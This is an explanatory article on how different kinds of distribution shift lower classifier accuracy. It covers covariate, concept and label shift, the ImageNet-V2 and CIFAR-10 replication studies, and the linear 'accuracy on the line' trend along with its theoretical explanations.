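# Why different kinds of distribution shift degrade models differently

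## Kinds of distribution shift and how a drop is measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data people later use it on. Most of the models discussed here are classifiers, which assign a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", to an input, such as an email. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels that people have attached to a large set of examples. Developers then measure the model's accuracy, the percentage of inputs it labels correctly, on a test set of examples held back from training.

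The test set is usually a random portion of the same collection as the training data. Both are then samples from one distribution, meaning a source that produces each kind of example at a fixed rate, and the test data are called in-distribution (ID). Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Accuracy on the Line* that a low test error guarantees performance only on new samples from exactly that distribution. Data from a different source are out-of-distribution (OOD), and accuracy often falls on them. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested a Python code completion model that correctly predicted 75.4% of method and class names in code repositories that also appeared in the training data, and 67.9% in repositories that did not.

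Accuracy does not always fall when the distribution shifts. Koh and colleagues also examined five datasets that they left out of their benchmark because the real shifts in them caused no appreciable drop. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) included only tasks on which well-tuned models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. The average drop on such benchmarks is therefore probably larger than in ordinary use.

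### The formal types

Let X stand for the input and Y for its label. P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X), "the probability of Y given X", how often each label goes with a given input. Their product is the joint distribution P(X,Y), the frequency of every pairing of input and label. It also splits the other way round, starting from the labels:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

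A distribution shift is any change in P(X,Y), and its formal type depends on which factor changes.

In an X-shift, or covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter trained on many users' mail and then used for a new user, who receives a different mix of messages. As long as users agree about what is spam, each message keeps its label, so a filter that was accurate on every kind of message would stay accurate. In a Y|X-shift, or concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, for example if the new user welcomes a newsletter that everyone else reported as spam. No filter that reads only the message can classify that newsletter correctly for both the new user and the others. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) briefly mentions an extreme case in which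 every label in a two-way task reverses, and a model's accuracy falls from 92.5% to 7.5%.

Label shift is defined by the other way of splitting the joint distribution, into P(Y) and P(X|Y). P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose 80% of people with a disease cough, and 10% of people without it do. If one patient in ten has the disease, 47% of coughing patients are sick. If an outbreak raises the share to three in ten, 77% are. The disease's symptoms haven't changed, but the best guess about a coughing patient has changed from healthy to sick. Label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes in its comparison of shift types. This kind of change in P(Y|X) is comparatively tractable because the inputs typical of each label stay the same.

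Which split is natural depends on whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, contrast credit card fraud, where a customer's behaviour determines the label, with medical diagnosis, where the disease determines the symptoms. They reserve covariate shift for problems like fraud detection and label shift for problems like diagnosis. They also thought that P(X) and P(Y|X) rarely change together, and that the problem is impossible to solve when they do. Later researchers stopped treating such mixtures as rare, and Gardner and colleagues hold that almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of changes in P(X), P(Y) and P(Y|X). According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026), a remedy designed for covariate shift alone or concept shift alone cannot handle both together.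 Researchers still use the types as a vocabulary, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies them to large general-purpose models.

Terms for distribution shift vary in meaning between papers. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found that some papers define "covariate shift" by a constant P(Y|X) and another defines it by a changing one. Gardner and colleagues use "label shift" for any change in P(Y), even if P(X|Y) also changes, and admit that this stretches the term.

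### Names for where a shift comes from

Benchmark names usually describe where a shift comes from, but not which factor of the joint distribution changed. In a domain shift, the data come from a source absent from training, such as a new hospital or camera. In a temporal shift, they come from a later period. In a subpopulation shift, the same groups are present in training and in use, but in different proportions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues stress that a change of time or place is a cause, which can produce covariate, concept or label shift depending on the problem. *Drift Happens* (2026) likewise describes change over time in terms of all three.

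Koh and colleagues put domain and subpopulation shift into one formula. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, each with its own fixed distribution P_d and a weight q_d:

P = Σ q_d · P_d

A shift is a domain shift if training and use have no domain in common, and a subpopulation shift if every domain in use also occurred in training and only the proportions differ. The boundary is blurred, since a hospital that supplied a handful of training examples technically counts as a training domain but is in practice new to the model. Some datasets combine both kinds of shift. A model for satellite images, for instance, has to work on images from later years than those in training and in every region of the world, including regions with few training images.

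Subpopulation shift, in which only the group proportions change, is a pure X-shift if the input reveals which group each example belongs to. If it doesn't, P(Y|X) can change overall even though it stays the same within each group. For example, an input might be equally common in groups A and B, but positive 80% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B. It would then be positive 75% of the time in a 90/10 mix of A and B, and 55% of the time in a 50/50 mix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists unrecorded factors of this kind among the causes of Y|X-shift, along with measurement error and changes in user behaviour. The formal type of a shift therefore depends partly on which variables were recorded.

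### Three drops of about ten points

Suppose the spam filter's training mail is 90% bulk mail (group A) and 10% personal mail (group B), and the text of a message shows which group it belongs to. The filter labels 95% of A and 70% of B correctly, so its ID accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. The new users below each have mail that differs from the training mail in one respect.

| What is different about the new user's mail | Calculation | Accuracy | Drop in points |
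|---|---|---|---|
| A and B arrive in equal numbers | 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 70 | 82.5% | 10.0 |
| The labels of 12% of A, chosen at random, are reversed | 0.9 × 84.2 + 0.1 × 70 | 82.8% | 9.7 |
| A fifth of the mail is in a language absent from training, on which the filter scores 45% | 0.8 × 92.5 + 0.2 × 45 | 83.0% | 9.5 |

Reversing a label makes the filter's right answers wrong and its wrong answers right. On A, the filter is therefore 95% accurate on the 88% of examples whose labels stay the same and 5% accurate on the 12% whose labels reverse, which gives an overall accuracy of 0.88 × 95 + 0.12 × 5 = 84.2%.

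The drops are almost the same size but call for different repairs, so knowing only that accuracy fell to about 83% is not enough to choose one. Cai and colleagues give a rough guide. For the user with equal amounts of A and B, the old training data are still valid but in the wrong proportions, so retraining with more weight on B may help. Reweighting does not help with the user whose tastes differ. That case calls for labels from this user or a new variable that captures the tastes, and if the reversals really follow no pattern, no filter can exceed 88% on A. The unfamiliar language calls for new messages in that language.

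A second filter gets 97% of A and 60% of B right. It beats the original filter on the training mix, where it scores 93.3%, but loses by four points on equal amounts of A and B, where it scores 78.5%. The order flips once B makes up more than a sixth of the mail. The model with higher ID accuracy can therefore have lower OOD accuracy, even when only the proportions change. However, Miller and colleagues found many shifts under which ID accuracy does rank models correctly in practice. After rescaling, the ID and OOD accuracies of very different models fell on one rising straight line.

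### The classical bound

Theory offers a limit on how far accuracy can move. The total variation distance d(D, D′) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event, where an event is any set of input-label pairs. "The model's label is correct" is such an event. It follows at once that, for every model f,

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′)

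In the spam example, the share of B rises from 10% to 50% for the user with equal amounts, so the distance is 0.4 and the upper bound on the change is 40 points. The bound is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 points for the reversed labels, if each message had one fixed label in training, and 20 points for the new language. The actual drops were 10.0, 9.7 and 9.5 points. The distance for the first shift is nearly four times that for the second, but their drops differ by less than half a point.

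The bound is loose because it must hold for every model. A filter that classified all of A correctly and all of B incorrectly would indeed fall from 90% to 50% accuracy. A filter equally accurate on both groups would lose nothing, and one more accurate on B would gain. The distance depends only on the data, so it is the same for the original filter, which loses 10.0 points, and for its rival, which loses 14.8.

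Ben-David and colleagues state the bound for error rates, with separate terms for inputs and labels. Here S is the source of the training data, T the target on which people use the model, and f_S and f_T are the labelling rules in each:

error_T ≤ error_S + d₁(S, T) + min{ E_S|f_S − f_T| , E_T|f_S − f_T| }

The distance d₁ depends only on the inputs. It is twice the total variation distance, so the limit is even looser and allows 80 points for equal amounts of A and B. The last term is the average disagreement between the two labelling rules over source or target inputs, whichever average is smaller. Ben-David and colleagues expected this term to be small in practice, but it accounts for the entire shift for the user with reversed labels.

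They noted that d₁ cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and that it includes differences that could not cause errors in any model under consideration. Their main theorem replaces it with a distance that counts only sets of inputs on which two models of the chosen class disagree, which can be estimated from unlabelled data. This adds another term to the bound, the lowest combined error that any single model of the class reaches on source and target together. The term depends on target labels, so unlabelled data cannot show whether it is small. Miller and colleagues' more basic objection is that bounds of this form make OOD accuracy predictable only where it nearly equals ID accuracy, whereas they observed OOD accuracies that were far below ID accuracy and still highly predictable from it.

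The unfamiliar language also exposes a gap in the definitions. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that f_S has no definite value on inputs that never occur in the source, so its average disagreement with f_T over the target is arbitrary. If a message never occurred before, it makes no sense to ask whether its label has changed. They instead pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, using the matching that moves one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, and compare labels within the pairs. They tested the resulting bound on 120 families of enzymes, predicting a transition temperature for mutated enzymes from families absent from training. The bound lay just above the actual error for most families, and Y|X-shift accounted for the failures. On PACS, a set of images in different artistic styles, the bound was looser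 but still rose and fell with the error. Calculating it requires labelled target data, which are enough to measure the target error directly, so the bound is useful for explaining a drop after the fact.

### Measures of the drop

The simplest measure is the shift gap, which is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy in percentage points, with both measured on examples held back from training. A positive gap is a drop in accuracy, though Gardner and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their drops are negative. The gap is a poor guide for choosing a model, since a filter that classifies by coin toss has a gap of zero. Gardner and colleagues also found that training methods meant to protect against domain shift could narrow the gap, but lowered ID accuracy in doing so.

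The plain gap between a model's scores on familiar and new data can also include a difference in how hard the two test sets are. Koh and colleagues discuss a model that finds wheat heads in photographs, trained on European fields and tested on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count even for a model trained on that region. To separate this difficulty from the effect of the shift, they tested two models on the same photographs. The model trained without the test regions scored 49.6%, and one trained on a mixture that included them scored 63.3%. Harder fields can't explain this 13.7-point difference, since the test photographs were the same. The method requires many labelled examples from the new source, so Koh and colleagues used the plain gap for several other datasets.

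Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. It is 70% for the original spam filter and 60% for its rival. Changing the mix of A and B can't push a filter's accuracy below that figure, so it is a useful floor under subpopulation shift. The floor doesn't hold if labels change or if a group nobody listed appears, such as the messages in a new language. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, note that work on subpopulation shift usually reports worst-group accuracy and work on domain shift usually reports average accuracy, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. For some datasets, Koh and colleagues use average accuracy as the ID figure and worst-group accuracy as the OOD figure. Measured this way, the original filter has a gap of 22.5 points before any new mail arrives.

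Effective robustness is a model's OOD accuracy minus the OOD accuracy that the trend for standard models predicts from its ID accuracy. A model can lose fifteen points of accuracy from ID to OOD data and still have positive effective robustness if standard models with the same ID accuracy lose twenty.

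## ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets collected a second time

A second test set collected in the same way as the first is about the mildest new data to test a model on. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected such test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two of the most widely used image classification benchmarks. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck. Standard ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, including 118 dog breeds. Researchers had measured their progress on both for about ten years. Recht and colleagues copied the original procedures as closely as they could, but accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 images and by 11 to 14 on the new ImageNet images.

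### Rebuilding the test sets

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures gathered by entering nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search word and listed the 25 most common words in each class. The mix of search words within a class matters because the most common word for airplanes was "stealth bomber", so a new set full of airliners would have looked quite different. One researcher then took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates under the original instructions. A second researcher removed the unclear ones. They sampled about 2,000 of the remaining images in the original proportions of search words, leaving out near-copies of existing CIFAR-10 images. They ran no classifier on the new images until the set was complete. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*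 (2018) introduced the resulting test set, CIFAR-10.1.

The original ImageNet team collected candidate pictures from Flickr and other sites and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which ones showed a given class. Recht and colleagues took Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period and showed workers the same kind of grid of 48 pictures, with some original ImageNet images mixed in. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who pick it as an example of its class. A low value usually means that the picture is confusing or the label is wrong. For each class, Recht and colleagues chose ten new images whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the original images. These 10,000 images make up ImageNet-V2. Their average selection frequency was 73%, against 71% for the original set, so by this measure the new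 images should have been no harder.

### Lower scores in almost the same order

The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on the new one. AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning popular, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. When an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a model's five best guesses, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the best competition entry five years earlier. On CIFAR-10, the best model lost only 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while common networks lost about eight.

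The ranking hardly changed. The top ImageNet model dropped to third place and the fourth moved up to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place. In percentages, two straight lines summarize the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so a point gained on the old test set brought more than a point on the new one.

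### Overfitting to the old test set

Many researchers suspected that a decade of reuse had spoiled the old test sets. A team that tries many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score partly fits its model to those particular test images. To separate this effect from others, Recht and colleagues split the drop into three parts. Let S and S′ be the old and new test sets, and D and D′ the distributions behind them:

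acc_S − acc_S′ = (acc_S − acc_D) + (acc_D − acc_D′) + (acc_D′ − acc_S′)

The first bracketed term is the adaptivity gap, which is a model's advantage on the old test images from such fitting. The second is the effect of the distribution shift, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way, so sampling error cannot explain an eleven-point drop.

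The adaptivity gap is harder to measure because nobody knows acc_D. But if it were large, it should have grown over the years, since later models came out of more rounds of selection on the same images. Later models would have gained less accuracy on the new images than on the original ones, but the slopes above 1 mean that they gained more. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting was an unlikely cause, but they could not exclude a penalty of the same size for every model. Detecting that would take a random part of the original data that someone had kept hidden, and they knew of none.

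Their other checks on CIFAR-10 are also evidence against overfitting. They reshuffled the old training and test images into five new splits and retrained three models on each. A network that had scored 93.6% on the original test set scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on the new splits, but 84.9% on CIFAR-10.1. If the models had been tailored to the original test images, the other splits should have been noticeably harder. About 8% of the original test images were near-copies of training images. Models almost always classify these near-copies correctly, but leaving them out would lower a model with 93% accuracy by only 0.6 points. Retuning one network's training settings for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%.

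### Harder images and a bias in selecting them

The remaining explanation is a difference in distribution, which was hard to detect on CIFAR-10. Recht and colleagues trained networks to tell old test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding half of the new images to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to at most 85.4%.

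The ImageNet results are clearer. Recht and colleagues assembled two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One contained the ten images per class that workers had selected most often, with an average selection frequency of 93%. Models scored an average of 2.1 points higher on it than on the original test set. The other contained images that at least 70% of workers had selected, with an average selection frequency of 85%, and models scored an average of 3.2 points lower than on the original. On ImageNet-V2, they scored an average of 11.8 points lower. All three new sets contained correctly labelled pictures from the same source, but average accuracy varied by about 14 points depending on how the images were chosen. This looks like an X-shift in the mix of easy and hard images.

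Workers had selected the ImageNet-V2 images slightly more often than the originals, yet the new images were harder to classify. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to noise in the selection frequencies. They compare the matching process to matching coins from two piles. Every coin in the first pile always lands heads, and the second pile contains fair coins. Someone who wants coins from the second pile that match the first flips each of them ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in a thousand passes. The chosen coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they are still fair, and another ten flips would show it.

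Recht and colleagues had about ten workers per image. The unfiltered Flickr pool contained many poor pictures, so a candidate that eight workers out of ten had selected was more likely to have been lucky than an ImageNet picture with the same count. Matching on the noisy counts therefore let in images with lower true selection frequencies. Engstrom and colleagues worked this out in a simplified model, where the true frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters a and b. The frequencies in ImageNet follow the same curve with a raised by one. With n workers per image, a share

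(a + b) / (n + a + b)

of the matched set has the frequencies of the unfiltered pool instead of those of ImageNet. For a = b = 2, that share is 29% with ten workers and 9% with forty. The bias shrinks as n grows but never disappears.

To measure the real bias, Engstrom and colleagues showed the images in both sets to 40 new workers each. Selection frequency averaged 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2, reversing the earlier order. Both figures are higher than before, probably because they paid more and admitted only workers with a good record. The bias also appears in the original data, so their changes to the task did not create it. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

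They then estimated how models would score if ImageNet-V2 had the same true selection frequencies as ImageNet. Reweighting the images by the new counts cut the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Counts from forty workers are still noisy, and using a statistical model that accounts for this noise, they estimated the remaining drop at 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Part of that drop may have a similar cause, because workers had approved ImageNet's pictures twice, years apart and perhaps by slightly different standards, but had approved the new pictures only once.

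The correction also changed the slope of the line from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of 0.09. Gains on the old test set still carry over in full to the new one, but there is no longer evidence that the gains on the new one are larger. The correction does not change the models' low scores on ImageNet-V2. Engstrom and colleagues explained that the images had changed in the property that Recht and colleagues had tried to hold constant.

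### Several valid labels, and how people score

Ordinary accuracy counts only one label per image as correct, although a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mouse. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the drop to such images. They found that about 48% of ImageNet-V2 images have more than one valid label, compared with 16% of the original ImageNet images. The 315 models they tested lost 6 to 14 points in ordinary accuracy, but 0 to 11 points when any valid label counted as correct. The drop was 0 to 6 points on a stricter measure that requires all of an image's labels and gives equal weight to images with one, two or more labels.

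These figures depend on labels that different teams made by different methods. Anzaku and colleagues labelled ImageNet-V2 for *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024), while the ImageNet labels come from an earlier project. If the second team accepted additional labels more readily, the share of images with several labels would differ even between identical test sets. Anzaku and colleagues also quote an estimate by a team that labelled samples of both sets, which gives much closer shares of 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNet-V2.

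For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), three of the researchers reviewed every label that 72 models had given to some 40,000 images from the old and new test sets, marking each label right or wrong. When any valid label counted as correct, all the models still scored 5 to 8 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on the original set. Since the same people judged both sets by the same standard, this is better evidence than the near-zero drops that Anzaku and colleagues found for some models. Images with more than one valid label probably account for several points of the original drop, but not for most of it.

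Shankar and colleagues also tested people. Five members of the team studied the 1,000 classes for two months and wrote a guide to the difficult ones. They then labelled 1,000 images from each set in random order, spending a median of 26 seconds per image.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a common network | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| Best model | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
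| Least accurate person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
| Most accurate person on ImageNet | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.8 |

None of the five people scored as much as a point lower on the new images, and one scored slightly higher. Three had already seen the images while reviewing the models' labels, and had waited six months to forget them. The other two had not seen them, and their scores were just as stable. With five people and 1,000 images per set, the scores are uncertain by one or two points, which is still small compared with the models' drops in accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the only such test is a smaller one by Recht and colleagues, in which nine graduate students labelled the images in each set that were hardest for models. On average, the students scored 0.8 points higher on the new images.

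This can be reconciled with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured, which suggest that people also find the new images less clear. The Mechanical Turk workers were untrained and chose quickly from a grid, while the five labellers had studied the classes and could look for as long as they liked. Someone who knows a class well can still recognize a less obvious example of it. The models of 2020 lost accuracy on such images. According to Shankar and colleagues, even a model trained on a thousand times as much data as ImageNet contains did not close the gap.

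### Thousands of models on one line

The straight lines that Recht and colleagues found might have appeared only with rebuilt test sets, or only with the convolutional networks that made up most of their sample. Miller and colleagues tested this with more than 3,000 models. For each pair of distributions, they trained many models on in-distribution (ID) data only, varying the model type, model size, training method and amount of data. They measured each model's accuracy on held-out ID data and on out-of-distribution (OOD) data, then plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis.

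Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the ends of the range, so the step from 98% to 99% is as long as the step from 50% to 61%. Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a straight line in plain percentages must eventually bend, but it can continue on the probit scale.

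Rescaling the scores that Recht and colleagues reported shows what a difference this makes:

| Model | Original | New | Drop in points | Drop on the probit scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet: best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
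| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet: Fisher vectors, an older method | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 | 0.32 |

Measured in percentage points, the best CIFAR-10 network looks four times as robust as the oldest method, but on the probit scale all three models lose the same amount. The slope of 1.69 therefore comes largely from measuring accuracy in percentages. The argument against overfitting still holds, because later models show no noticeable extra drop on CIFAR-10, but nothing in the table suggests that they are better protected against the shift.

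Recht and colleagues had sketched a simple way in which such a pattern could arise. Suppose that every image has a difficulty, every model has a skill, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(skill − difficulty). If difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then a model's accuracy on the whole test set is

accuracy = Φ( (skill − m) / √(s² + 1) )

On the probit scale, accuracies on two such test sets always lie on a straight line. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied in difficulty, m rises, s stays the same, and every model's probit accuracy falls by the same amount. Recht and colleagues offered this as an illustration and warned against taking it for the true explanation.

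Miller and colleagues found that a straight line fit their results very closely. R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models on ImageNet-V2 and 0.997 for 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.2. *CIFAR 10.2*, by Lu, Nott and colleagues, introduced this second rebuilt test set, with 10,000 training and 2,000 test images. *Deephys* (2023), a study of what individual units in a network respond to, reports many mislabelled and difficult images in CIFAR-10.2. Wrong labels would mean that part of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10.2 comes from a Y|X-shift, but the models still lie close to a line.

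The pattern also holds beyond rebuilt test sets. R² was 0.991 for CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but uses pictures from ImageNet, and 0.990 when Miller and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog. Accuracies on satellite images from later years also fell along a line. An R² this high is easier to reach when accuracies cover a wide range, as they did here, and individual models can still miss the line by a percentage point or two.

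Changing the type of model, the length of training or the amount of training data made little difference to the line. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by its closest training examples, fell on the same line as modern networks. Networks tested after every pass through the training data also fell on it, as did networks trained on anything from 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Networks with less training or less data had lower ID accuracy, and their OOD accuracy was about what the line predicts from it. R² was 0.99 in each of these experiments. So more data of the same kind improved OOD accuracy only by improving ID accuracy, and gave no effective robustness.

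### A Gaussian model of the line

To explain why such different models lie on one line, Miller and colleagues derived the pattern in a simple case with two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x is a vector of d numbers equal to y·μ plus random noise, where μ is a fixed vector that separates the classes and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of these numbers, θ·x, and predicts the class from the sum's sign.

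The sum θ·x follows a normal distribution with mean y(θ·μ) and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the weight vector. The answer is right when the sum has the same sign as y. The probability of that is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), so on the probit scale

Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now let the distribution shift. The class vector becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a vector of length 1 in a random direction, and the noise becomes γσ. Putting these into the same formula gives

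Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/γσ) · (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

The first term is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The slope is below 1 if the classes move closer together (a smaller α) or the noise grows (a larger γ). The second term depends on how far the classifier's weights happen to point in the direction of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance, so θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is typically about 1/√d. More exactly, with probability at least 1 − δ the deviation from the line is at most

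(β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

With β = 0.5 and σ = γ = 1, a classifier's accuracy has a 95% probability of being within about three percentage points of the 87.5% predicted by the line if d = 100, and within a tenth of a point if d = 100,000.

Miller and colleagues simulated the case α = 0.7 and γ = 1, where the slope is 0.7:

| ID accuracy | Probit | Probit × 0.7 | OOD accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
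| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% | 7.8 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 7.5 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% | 4.2 |

The most accurate model loses the fewest percentage points of accuracy, but its error rate grows fivefold, from 1% to 5.2%, while the weakest model's error rate grows by only two fifths. Better models therefore again look more robust by the first measure and less robust by the second. In the simulation, nearest-neighbour classifiers also followed the line, although the derivation covers only linear classifiers.

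The model differs greatly from photo classification. It has two classes, and its line always passes through 50% accuracy on both axes, whereas the rebuilt test sets lowered every classifier's accuracy by roughly the same amount. The model is mainly useful for showing which conditions are necessary for the line.

### What takes models off the line

One condition is that the direction of the shift is independent of the models. Suppose an adversary knows the weights of one classifier and chooses Δ to point exactly against them. Then θ·Δ/‖θ‖ is −1 instead of nearly 0. In the example above, with σ = 1, the classifier with 95% ID accuracy would fall to 74% instead of 87.5%. Another classifier with the same ID accuracy but different weights might lose much less, so ID accuracy would no longer predict accuracy under the shift.

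Pretraining, which means training a model on other data first, can have the opposite effect. If those data contain information about Δ, the weights can align partly with it, which makes the second term positive and puts the model above the line. When Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on CIFAR-10, the networks were more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 but stayed on the line. ImageNet networks applied to the same images without any training on CIFAR-10 left the line and came closer to equal accuracy on both sets, though they still did worse on CIFAR-10.2. Miller and colleagues infer that part of the usual drop comes from biases that models acquire from CIFAR-10's training images, and part from images that are harder for current methods in general. On some other shifts, pretrained models leave the line even after further training.

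The line also holds only if the covariance of the noise is proportional to that of the data. Covariance describes how much images vary in each direction, and real images vary much more in some directions than in others because neighbouring pixels tend to be light or dark together. Suppose one classifier relies on a feature with variance 1 and another on a feature with variance 0.01, and both are 95% accurate. If noise adds 10% to each variance, both fall to 94%. If noise instead adds 0.1 to each variance, the first falls to 94% and the second to 69%, so noise of equal strength in all directions destroys the line.

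Miller and colleagues checked this prediction on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with artificial damage such as blur, fog and noise. Gaussian noise that changes each pixel independently was among the exceptions to the linear pattern, with an R² of only 0.44. When they tested the same models on noise with the covariance of the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. This is good evidence that covariance matters, since they kept the noise at a similar strength and changed only the shape of its covariance. Covariance can't be the only factor, because 0.93 is still below the 0.990 for fog. The linear fit was also better on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 for every kind of damage, and Miller and colleagues could not explain why. Their theory also can't predict which real shifts will preserve the linear pattern, and tissue slides from a new hospital were among the clearest exceptions.

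*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that the line can slope downwards, with models that have higher ID accuracy doing worse on OOD data, when the data contain both wrong labels and nuisance features that are irrelevant to the true label. In an experiment with coloured images of handwritten digits, the usual rising pattern weakened as the share of wrong labels grew. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have fairly clean labels, so carelessly labelled data may not show such regular lines.

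### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, explain the line by the similarity of the models, without assuming any particular distribution as the Gaussian model does. They observe that a more accurate model usually gets right almost everything that a less accurate one gets right. In every pair drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the weaker model was correct and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of images, and in 76% of the pairs this happened on less than 5%. If two models with 60% and 70% accuracy made their mistakes independently, it would happen on 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of images.

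In the ideal case, a stronger model is never wrong where a weaker one is right. If three such models have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the images fall into layers. All three models classify the first 60% correctly, only the second and third classify the next 10% correctly, and only the third classifies another 10% correctly. Each model's accuracy is the sum of the layers it classifies correctly. A shift changes the sizes of these layers. If it changes them all by similar factors, the new accuracies plotted against the old ones stay close to a straight line.

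Both conditions are necessary. Mania and Sra construct a shift under which the three models stay layered but score 50%, 90% and 90%, because the middle layer grows from 10% to 40% of the images. This puts the second model 20 points above the line through the other two. In another example, the shift is no larger than the one between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, but the models make independent mistakes. They score 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, so the second model ranks last and is 16 points off the line. If the models were layered, a shift of that size could move it at most 5.5 points off the line.

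Unlike the total variation distance in the classical bound, this measure of shift compares only the probabilities that particular models are right or wrong together. Two distributions can therefore be far apart in total variation while the models' accuracies still fall on the line. The account also suggests why so many changes to a model leave it on the line. If the changed model still learns images in the same order, its accuracy rises or falls on the same images as other models' accuracy does. A model can leave the line only if it correctly classifies images that other models of the same accuracy get wrong.

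Checking the condition requires labels for the new data, and a developer who has those can measure accuracy directly. But a developer can measure how often two models agree without any labels. According to *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024), when the ID and OOD agreement rates of pairs of models form a straight line on the probit scale, the models' accuracies form a line with the same slope and intercept. The developer can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate each model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

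## ImageNet models tested on many shifts at once

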